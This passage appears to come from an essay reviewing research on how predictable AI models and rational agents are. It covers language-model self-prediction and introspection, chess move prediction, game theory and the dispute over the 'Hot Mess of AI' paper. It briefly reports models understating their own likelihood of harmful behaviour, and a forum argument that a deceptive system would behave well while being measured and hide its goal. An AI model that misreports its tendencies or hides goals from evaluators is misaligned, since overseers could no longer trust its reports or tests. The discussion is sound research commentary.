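| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

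The models' predictions reflected something about how AI systems behave, but very little about how they differed from one another. When the models could see the exact questions, their answers scored 0.27 against their own behaviour and 0.25 against other models' behaviour. When a model saw its own results from other parts of a test, its forecasts scored 0.19, while another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 from the same record. The outsider predicted better than the agent, like Lloyd's wife, who knew what he would have for lunch. An average of the other models' actual behaviour, with no predictions from any model, scored 0.53.

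A poor score at self-prediction would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing to know about itself that others didn't. On a test of how well models did in different exam subjects, only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. On tests of whether models follow a company's policy while carrying out tasks, the share was as high as about 97 per cent, and self-prediction was still weak. However, the models in those tests saw only the start of a long interaction, so they may have failed because such interactions are hard to predict.

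Models predicted harmful behaviour at rates about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Someone who wants an honest forecast of a model's misbehaviour may therefore do better to ask the model about AI agents in general.

### Temperature and hidden states

Other researchers have asked models about their present state instead of their future behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then guess whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (monsters from a video game). At nearly every temperature, the models guessed "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. When the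 team used only clearly high and clearly low temperatures, the models guessed no better than chance and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

The sampling routine applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network never receives the setting directly, but its own text could have provided a clue. In the earlier example of a network choosing between "yes", "perhaps" and "no", the unlikely "no" comes up about 2 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but about 19 per cent at a temperature of 2. If a model's text contains a "no" and the model can recover how unlikely that word was, it has good evidence of a high temperature that an outside reader lacks. These models apparently did not use this evidence.

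Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a process counts as introspection only if it gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a patient who learns from a thermometer that she has a fever has not introspected, because a nurse could have read it too.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found the same weakness in experiments on activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into groups according to a model's activations, and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the group of a new sentence. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the groups as well from the words' initial encodings, before the network had processed them. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning,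 the models' accuracy dropped to nearly what they would have scored by always guessing the larger group.

They also revisited an experiment in which Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. Two open models noticed fairly often, with few false alarms. But the models also reported an injected thought when the researchers left the activations alone and told them in the prompt that they were obsessed with the concept. The models could not reliably tell the two cases apart, even when they could answer that the prompt was the cause, so they seem to have noticed something odd without knowing what it was.

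Language models can report one kind of change inside them that a reader of the text could not detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences and left the words unchanged. The model, OLMo 3 32B, identified the altered sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers made the change a few layers deeper in the network. Someone who could look inside the model would have done better, because a simple classifier that read the activations was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Early in training, the classifier was already right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance.

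### Larger models and trained models

Larger models are not clearly better at predicting themselves. The older GPT-3.5 showed almost no ability to do so in Binder and colleagues' experiments, so some minimum of skill seems necessary. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models gave more useful explanations in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and, to some extent, in the Gemma 3 family, but they found no clear trend among the leading commercial models.

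Blandfort and Pawar found no significant difference between small and frontier models in how well they described their own behaviour. The estimated gain was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Where frontier models did predict better, they also predicted other models better, which suggests they had learned more about AI systems in general.

Training has a much larger effect, but only on some kinds of self-prediction. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, a newer Llama model's accuracy on questions about single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2 per cent. The model's predictions of its own general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

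Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation. A network that has read a prompt is already computing its answer, so training only has to connect a report to information already in the network. But no single computation includes how often the model gives in to users across a hundred conversations. This would also explain why the models in *Looking Inward* failed to predict their long outputs, since the end of a story depends on words that the sampling routine has not yet drawn.

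Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily they agreed with statements. One measure of this tendency shifted by 0.27 in the Llama model and by only 0.05 in a Gemma model. Llama's predictions after training therefore partly described its earlier behaviour. Election forecasts have a similar problem, because publishing a forecast can change how people vote. Researchers can measure the model's new behaviour and train it again, but that may shift the behaviour again, so repeating the process helps only if the shifts get smaller. Gemma's behaviour had nearly settled after one round.

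Karvonen and colleagues limited the problem by penalising the model during training whenever its output on ordinary conversations drifted from the original model's. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but it did not predict itself any better, so drift was probably not what had limited its accuracy.

### Whether models have special access to their next action

The type of behaviour explains part of the disagreement. The positive results come from predicting one answer, or a decision on a very similar case, while the clearest negative results come from predicting tendencies across many situations. This can't explain all of it, because Karvonen and colleagues also asked about single conversations. But a careful reader can often tell from the conversation whether changing a variable's name would matter, as Claude Opus did. General knowledge is much less useful for predicting the second character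 of Llama's answer, which leaves more room for private information, or mere resemblance, to help.

The outsider's knowledge also matters. In the February study, the outsider came from another family of models and had seen one answer, and the model's own explanations had a small advantage. In August, the outsider had the same 23,944 examples, and the advantage was gone. Training alone cannot explain the difference, since the models in February had none and those in both *Looking Inward* and the August study had plenty. The most useful next experiment would repeat the test from *Looking Inward* with a near-twin as the outsider. If the near-twin predicted the model as well as the model predicted itself, their resemblance would be enough to explain the original result.

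*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research on the workings of neural networks, concludes that models can have privileged access to themselves on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. That seems right, though it may overstate how well they can predict their next action. A model trained for the task can predict simple features of its next answer better than a different model can. Without such training, the best evidence is of an advantage of a few points. Anyone who has the model's weights can predict its answers better than the model does in either case by giving a copy the same prompt several times. The accuracy of this method is limited mainly by how much the answers vary between runs.

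People are often thought to know what they will do next in a way that nobody else can, partly because they decide it. These experiments barely test that idea, because a model answering a question about a hypothetical prompt is predicting what it would do rather than deciding what to do, like someone asked about a job offer five years from now. Current models predict their own behavior at most slightly better than a well-informed outsider can, and only in a narrow range of cases. They are often worse than the outsider at predicting their general tendencies.

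## Whether better reasoning makes an agent more or less predictable

An outsider with no special access to an agent can forecast its actions by asking what it would be sensible to do. This should work best for sensible agents, so better reasoning seems to make an agent more predictable. But a good reasoner may also find an option the outsider has overlooked, or may have a rival who would benefit from knowing its plans. In both cases, better reasoning can make its actions harder to predict.

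### Assuming that an agent is rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of forecasting the intentional stance, and in *True Believers* (1981) he compared it with two other ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to a thing's parts. From the design stance, you assume that a thing will do what its designers meant it to do, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

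In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who could track every particle would need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and it would have to include the car slowing at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

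The listener has forecast an outcome, as you do when you expect a friend to get you to the airport. The intentional stance is worse at forecasting particular actions. Dennett admitted that it cannot predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use in a speech. In chess, it can predict a single move only when one is clearly best. Otherwise, Dennett estimated, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so an observer can narrow the options but not predict the exact move.

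The method also works only if the agent is fairly rational. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward, but people forget things, get tired and sometimes seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and then the method gives no clear prediction. So, other things being equal, an observer who knows an agent's goals should find it easier to predict as it becomes more rational. But many predictable things are not rational at all. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could describe as wanting above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world. That description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, which everyone already knew.

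### The power to act against reason

An agent whose reasons leave it only one thing to do may be more predictable but, according to the philosopher Susan Wolf, not necessarily less free. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) argued that people who do the right thing for the right reasons are free in the sense that moral responsibility requires, even if they could not have done otherwise. She argued that people who do wrong, however, are responsible only if they could have done otherwise.

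Suppose you see a toddler fall into a pond, and your character makes it impossible for you to stand by. A friend could predict with near certainty that you would wade in. To become less predictable, you would have to become able to let the child drown for no reason. In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a review of the book in which Wolf developed her view, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) report that she asks why anyone would want to be able to "make choices on no basis even when a basis exists".

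Fischer and Ravizza reject Wolf's asymmetry between good and bad actions, but only her claim about good actions matters for predictability, and that claim is persuasive. An agent that sometimes ignored good reasons would be harder to predict but no better off, like a chess player who chose moves by throwing dice.

Wolf holds that several courses of action may be right, even given a person's community and circumstances, so reason does not always settle what to do. In such cases, an equally reasonable observer could list the right actions but might not know which one the person will choose.

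### One good option or several

Noughts and crosses is simple enough to show exactly how the number of good options affects predictability. Two perfect players always draw. Compare a beginner who picks an empty square at random with a perfect player who picks at random among the squares that do not lose:

| Decision | Empty squares | Squares that do not lose | Chance of predicting the beginner | Chance of predicting the perfect player |
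|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | 9 | 9 | 11% | 11% |
| Reply to a centre opening | 8 | 4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Reply to a corner opening | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 100% |

In noughts and crosses, the only safe reply to a corner opening is the centre, so a player who reasons perfectly is completely predictable there. Perfect reasoning doesn't affect how predictable the opening move is, because all nine squares lead to a draw if both sides play perfectly.

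The number of good options also depends on the goal. If the perfect player prefers a win to a draw and knows the opponent is a beginner, the nine openings are no longer equally good. A corner opening leaves the beginner one safe reply out of eight, while the centre or the middle of a side leaves four. The perfect player should therefore start in a corner, and an observer who knows this can predict the opening one time in four instead of one in nine.

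The observer has to understand the game too. A child who does not know why the centre is the only safe reply to a corner can only guess among eight squares, so the child finds the perfect player's reply as hard to predict as the beginner's.

An observer who shares the beginner's mistakes can predict beginners better than masters. Suppose a chess position offers a free pawn, but taking it loses the queen six moves later. Nine out of ten beginners take the pawn, while nine out of ten masters leave it and make the same quiet move. An observer who misses the danger expects everyone to take the pawn, and is right about 90 per cent of the beginners but only 10 per cent of the masters. Someone who sees the danger and knows how strong each player is predicts 90 per cent of both groups correctly. The masters are as consistent as the beginners, but predicting them takes more skill. Vingean uncertainty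 about a smarter agent's next action comes from the observer's lack of that skill.

### Predicting human chess moves

Researchers have trained programs on millions of online chess games to predict people's moves. Every player has a rating, from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Each program receives positions from real games and predicts one move for each. Its score is the share of positions in which the person played the predicted move.

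In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a chess program that gives one answer per position cannot predict the moves of players of every strength almost perfectly, because stronger and weaker players choose different moves. They therefore built Maia, a set of models that each learned from players of a different strength.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, compared several predictors on the same games. One was Stockfish, a superhuman chess program that makes no attempt to imitate people. It names the move that it calculates to be best, so using it as a predictor amounts to taking the intentional stance with a very good knowledge of chess. Maia-2 is a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. The table gives the percentage of moves that each one predicted correctly:

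| Predictor | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, shallow search (depth 3) | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.7 |
| Stockfish, deeper search (depth 15) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Stockfish predicts stronger players' moves more accurately, while the Maia model trained on weak players' games predicts them less accurately. Searching deeper raises Stockfish's accuracy by 0.6 points for the weakest group and 3.9 for the strongest, as one would expect if the strongest players find more of the moves that a deeper search finds. Maia-2 is the most accurate predictor for all three groups, and its accuracy varies by only 2.4 points between them, with the highest for the middle group.

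Tang and colleagues also found that all the models generally had more trouble predicting bad moves than good ones. There are many ways to go wrong, and players usually try to avoid them.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a predictor called Allie that learned only from human games. It predicted 55.7 per cent of players' moves without looking ahead and 55.9 per cent when it could look ahead. The gain was clearer for players rated 2300 and above, whose moves depend more on looking ahead. Accuracy also increased as games went on and rose sharply near the end, perhaps because fewer sensible moves remain.

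The best accuracy so far is 57.1 per cent, achieved by a model called Maia-3. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), who trained the model, attribute its remaining errors partly to the players' inconsistency, which no model could remove, and partly to its failure to understand what the players are doing. They think accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent for weak players because their play is simple but inconsistent, and that strong play is consistent but sophisticated.

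Two of their experiments support this. Making the model larger helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. Showing it earlier positions from the game helped most with weak players, probably by giving it clues about the individual player. Accuracy dropped here for ratings above 2600. Monroe and colleagues do not know whether the best possible predictor would show the same drop or keep getting more accurate as players got stronger.

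These experiments measure inconsistency only indirectly. The estimate for weak players comes from the point at which models stop improving, and a better model might still predict their moves more accurately. A direct test would give the same people the same positions several times, with enough other positions in between for them to forget their earlier answers. Stronger players also reach different positions than weaker players do, and those positions may have more or fewer good moves. Still, the results fit both arguments about reason. As players improve, they make fewer erratic moves, but the predictor needs more skill to see why the remaining moves are good.

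### Matching pennies

Chess players usually have little need to hide their next move, because the opponent sees it before replying. A move that is best against every reply is still best when the opponent expects it. Hiding a move can matter more when both players choose at the same time.

In matching pennies, A and B each put down a coin. If both show heads or both show tails, B pays A a dollar. Otherwise A pays B a dollar. Suppose B plays heads with probability q. Then A's average winnings per round are:

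- q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for playing heads
- (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q for playing tails

If B plays heads 60 per cent of the time, A can win an average of 20 cents a round by always playing heads. A can win as much by always playing tails if B plays heads 40 per cent of the time. Knowing B's probability of playing heads helps A unless that probability is exactly 1/2. The same calculation applies to A's choice, so each player can avoid being exploited only by playing heads and tails with equal probability.

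When both do this, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and this game has only one. An observer who knows the theory can state both players' probabilities exactly but will guess the next coin correctly only half the time. Someone who always played heads would be perfectly predictable and would lose a dollar a round to an opponent who noticed.

However, reason does not always require a player to be as unpredictable as possible. Suppose that B must pay three dollars when both coins show heads, and the other payments stay the same. A's average winnings are now 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 for heads and 1 − 2q for tails, which are equal when q = 1/3. B should therefore play heads only a third of the time, and a similar calculation shows that A should too. An observer who always guesses tails for either player will be right two times out of three. Knowing that A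 favors tails does not help B, because A wins 33 cents a round on average whichever side B plays.

Tennis players face a similar problem with the direction of their serves. If a server won more points by serving to the left than to the right, she should serve left more often until the receiver adjusted. In equilibrium, both directions should win equally often. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) tested this on nearly half a million serves in professional matches. The men's results were very close to the theory and the women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

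*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) used a different test. It counted serves at the receiver's body as a third direction and checked whether every way of choosing serves gave the same chance of winning the whole service game. The chances differed, and most elite servers could have won significantly more often with a better strategy. So expertise seems to bring players closer to the ideal mixture, but not all the way. Equal success on both sides is also only indirect evidence of unpredictability, since a server who strictly alternated between left and right could have it too.

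### When rational players cannot learn to predict each other

The players in the dollar version of matching pennies can work out each other's strategies because they know what both of them want. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved that without this knowledge, perfectly rational players may never learn to predict each other, however long they play.

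In their example, the players win treats instead of dollars:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A and B play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat or minds paying for it. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending with heads. A expects tails next, so he plays tails. If B is good at predicting A, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. If she doesn't foresee it, her own forecast is wrong.

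Both forecasts can be good only if at least one player is about to choose at random and the other has the probabilities roughly right. But a perfectly rational player is willing to choose at random only when both options are equally good. Suppose that B values chips at 1 and a coke at 1.5, and that buying a cone costs her 2 and buying a shake 3. If she thinks that A will play heads with probability h, heads is worth 1 − 3h to her and tails is worth 4.5h − 3. The two are equal only when h is exactly 8/15, or about 53.3 per cent. If her forecast is 53 per cent, she should always play heads, and if it is 54 per cent, always tails.

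B bases her forecast on the record of play, which can take only a finite number of forms by any given day. Her tastes can take any value in a continuous range, and they do not affect her forecast because she can learn nothing about A's tastes from her own. The probability that her forecast and her tastes match exactly is therefore zero.

The economist James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about today's result. Patient players are harder to deal with, because they might settle into some complicated pattern that involves no chance and that both can follow. Foster and Young ruled this out for games in which one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. In outline:

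1. Suppose that both players forecast each other well over a long stretch of days.
2. Each can be sure of roughly breaking even on average by tossing a fair coin every day, so neither expects to lose much. Since their gains and losses nearly cancel, and their forecasts are accurate, neither expects to win much either.
3. If one player were almost certain to play heads on some day, the other would foresee it and expect a clear profit. So both must be choosing at random on every day of the stretch.
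4. A player who does this must find playing heads throughout the stretch exactly as good as playing tails throughout. For tastes drawn from a continuous range, the probability of this is again zero.

The theorem depends on a precise meaning of "learns to predict". Let p_t be the probability that a player gives to the opponent's playing heads on day t, and q_t the probability with which the opponent is really going to play heads. For a game with two actions, the player learns to predict if the average squared error

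[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p_T − q_T)²] / T

shrinks to zero as the number of days T grows. The player does not have to foresee how a coin will land, and may make bad forecasts from time to time if they become rare enough. But someone who always forecasts 50 per cent, while the opponent is certain to play one side or the other, has an average error of 0.25 forever.

Foster and Young proved that, for almost all preferences the players might have, at least one player never learns to predict opponents' behavior, and the players do not come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever rule they use to learn from past play and however much they care about the future.

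Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved what seems to be the opposite, that rational players do learn to predict each other. They assumed that each player's initial beliefs give some probability to the strategy the other is using. John Nachbar objected that this assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses by tossing a biased coin, and tries to learn the bias. Each then works out the best reply to that coin and plays heads or tails for certain, so neither is tossing a coin. Both are wrong about how the other chooses, and more evidence about the bias does not correct this.

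The argument assumes that players act on any difference in value, however small. When B's forecast is 53 per cent, she loses only 0.025 units of value by playing tails instead of heads. If she were willing to toss a coin whenever the difference was that small, the proof would no longer apply. Players who ignore such small differences may therefore be able to predict each other where perfectly rational players cannot.

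Foster and Young also stress that it is the players who have difficulty predicting each other, and that an outside observer may still find regularities in their average behaviour. For example, if each player in ordinary matching pennies assumes that the opponent will play heads as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply, the overall share of heads approaches 50 per cent for both, which is the equilibrium share. But they play heads and tails in longer and longer runs. Each player's forecast is close to 50 per cent, even though the opponent is certain to play one side.

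An observer who knew the players' rules and goals, and said nothing to them, could predict every move in such a game, apart from ties, because the rules involve no chance. The players can't predict each other as well because they don't know each other's rules, and because each acts on a forecast that the other can then prove wrong.

### More computing power

Foster and Young's players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard studied two programs with unequal computing power. In Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, an evader produces a 0 or a 1 each round, and a predictor tries to guess it. The evader sees all the earlier predictions, and the predictor sees all the earlier digits. Hibbard proved that for any limit on the evaders' running time, there is a predictor that, from some round on, guesses every digit correctly against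 any evader within that limit.

The winning predictor keeps a list of possible evaders, adding longer programs as the game goes on. Each round, it runs every program on the list against the record of predictions so far and discards those that would not have produced the digits it has seen. It then predicts whatever the first remaining program would do next. After a while, each wrong program can cause at most one more mistake before the predictor discards it. The real evader is also on the list, so the mistakes eventually stop.

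Flipping this predictor's output produces an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the same time limit. Either side can win if it has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents. But as Lewis and Richardson pointed out about Scriven's predictor and avoider, the two sides cannot each have more computing power than the other.

However, the predictor in the proof has an enormous computing advantage. There are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits, and running each for a million steps would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps for a single prediction. So Hibbard also tried programs with modest resources that used tables to learn their opponents' habits. The winner of each round got a bigger table and the loser a smaller one. Under a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. This shows how an early advantage can grow when winning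 brings more computing power, but Hibbard had built that feedback into the experiment.

An agent with more computing power can outpredict a rival that follows a rule, but not one that chooses at random. A player who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, however powerful. A pseudo-random generator does not give the same protection, because it is a program that a sufficiently powerful opponent could simulate. In Hibbard's experiments, enough random choices stopped either side from keeping all the resources.

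### Conditions for more or less predictability

Whether better reasoning makes an agent's next action easier to predict depends on how many good options there are, what the observer can work out, and who would benefit from a correct forecast:

| Situation | Effect of better reasoning on predicting the action |
|---|---|
| One action is best and the observer can identify it | Easier |
| One action is best but the observer cannot find it | Harder, if the observer could foresee the agent's earlier mistakes |
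| Several actions are equally good and the observer can list them | Easier until the agent stops choosing bad ones, then no easier |
| A rival would profit from foreseeing the action | Harder for a player with predictable habits, until it reaches the equilibrium mixture |
| A partner would profit from foreseeing the action | Usually easier |

Unlike rivals, partners benefit from being predictable to each other. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to know which way the other will swerve, so sensible drivers keep to the side that law or custom prescribes. Left and right may otherwise be equally good, but it is better to choose the side the other driver expects.

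Several of these conditions can apply to the same action. A footballer who gets better at penalties will hit the target more often, so a spectator may predict more confidently whether she will score. If she used to favour the left, she will also learn to vary the side, so the goalkeeper will be less sure which way to dive.

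## Whether more capable models behave less predictably

Better reasoning can make an agent easier or harder to predict, so only measurement can show whether language models become more predictable as they improve. Their average loss falls smoothly with size, but knowing it helps little in predicting how a model will respond to a particular request. Researchers have therefore studied how much a model's answers vary when it repeats a task, how similar different models' answers are, and how well anyone can forecast which tasks a model will succeed at.

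### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale may always show two kilograms too much, or it may show a different weight every time the same person steps on it. Statisticians call a constant error bias and a fluctuating one variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, split each model's error into two parts and defined error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

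error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Take a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. In one version of the calculation, the answer A becomes the list (1, 0, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on, and the error is the squared distance from the correct list. If a model answers A in 60 per cent of runs and B in the rest, its average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The squared distance from this average to the correct answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is the bias term. The scatter of the separate runs around the average adds a variance of 0.48. Other patterns of answers give:

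| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Best possible forecast of the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 90% |

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that would disappear if one could average a great many runs, not how hard the model is to predict. A model that is right nine times out of ten is far easier to predict than one that guesses at random, yet it scores 0.90 and the random guesser scores 0.50.

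Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is variance, can also rise while a model becomes steadier. If an older model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.02 is variance, its error-incoherence is 0.2. If a newer model has an error of 0.02, of which 0.015 is variance, its error-incoherence is 0.75, even though it makes a fifth of the error and varies less.

The idea goes back to an informal survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, ran in 2023. He asked acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six others by how coherently they behave. Within each category, the second group tended to rank entities as less coherent when the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. But the judges disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suggested a less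 interesting explanation, that people see incoherence when they don't understand an intelligent creature's plans. Frosini's observer, who lacks the descriptions to follow what an entity is doing, would make the same mistake.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues wanted to replace these opinions with measurements. They tested models at or near the frontier in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included MMLU, harder science questions (GPQA), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question. For MMLU and GPQA, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so some of the variance comes from the prompt and not from the sampling routine.

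The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning the models write out before they answer. The team sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found this pattern across the models and tasks. On one safety question, about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. The team therefore also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs when the team counted actions instead of words.

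This comparison controls for how hard a question is but not for other differences between questions. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the listed answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. The pattern would then reflect the questions more than the models. Also, although reasoning that happened to run long was associated with higher error-incoherence, when the team raised the reasoning budget that developers can set, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

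The results for model size were mixed. The team sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, where the results were very noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

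In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that repeatedly steps downhill to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network read its current position as a string of digits, predicted the next step, and then continued from its own predictions. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance. The team concluded that the networks learned which point to aim for more quickly than they learned to reach it consistently.

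The last experiment tested whether averaging several answers reduces incoherence. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As expected from theory, averaging four answers cut the variance to a quarter and left the bias unchanged. For a model with a bias term of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, this would lower error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. Averaging therefore gives steadier answers when a question can be asked several times, but an agent can't use it to correct an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

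### The dispute over "incoherence"

The first version of the paper used the plain word "incoherence", and its abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense, in which an incoherent agent is bad at pursuing goals. By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias a thousand times smaller would be almost completely incoherent, though it would hardly ever go wrong. The definition would also make a broken model perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question.

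RobertM also thought the abstract presented the results on model size selectively. He argued that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He gave little weight to the results from the trained optimizer, because the small networks missed the target through lack of ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

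One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The paper's current version uses "error-incoherence" in most places, and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes an "inconsistent relationship" between error-incoherence and model intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy writing in the original post. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post on the forum, attributes most of the disagreement to a single word with several meanings.

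Sohl-Dickstein still defended the paper, pointing out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of its three comparisons, the survey and the trained optimizer. But the survey recorded opinions, and the optimizer is a very simple substitute for a model that does useful work. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 results are the most relevant to chatbots, and they show no general increase with model size.

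The argument was about what the results imply for much more powerful systems. Hägele and colleagues suggested that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody chose. In their example, an AI system meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They reasoned partly that systems that consistently optimize one thing are an infinitely small fraction of all possible systems. RobertM answered, quoting a Claude model, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training easily produces those. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was his point, since every such property takes hard work to train.

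A commenter who defended the paper made a better argument for its relevance. If training produced a highly skilled system with the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, because it would be able to achieve that goal. Failures that differ from run to run are therefore some evidence against this outcome. RobertM objected that a deceptive system would behave well while researchers were measuring it, and its ordinary slips would look random. Both points seem right. The measurements describe the mistakes that models make on exams and software repairs, and they would not reveal a goal that a system hides during such tests.

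Another commenter observed that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. A perfect player of matching pennies would look highly incoherent if someone marked heads as the correct answer. This limits how far the measure can extend to agents that compete, but it does not count against the exam results, where each question has one correct answer.

Variance may also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that forgets an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, one that fails to look up something it could easily have checked, and one that understands the situation but has the wrong priorities. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the mistake goes away, but does not run the test. If forgetting is the main cause, an observer could predict more failures on long tasks without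 knowing anything about the model's goals.

### How consistently agents succeed

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents that can do a task do it every time. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and the middle of 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench has customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, and the study used 26 of them after leaving out 24 that contained errors.

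Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, so the sampling routine caused little of the variation. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, a task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Readers spotted a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper.

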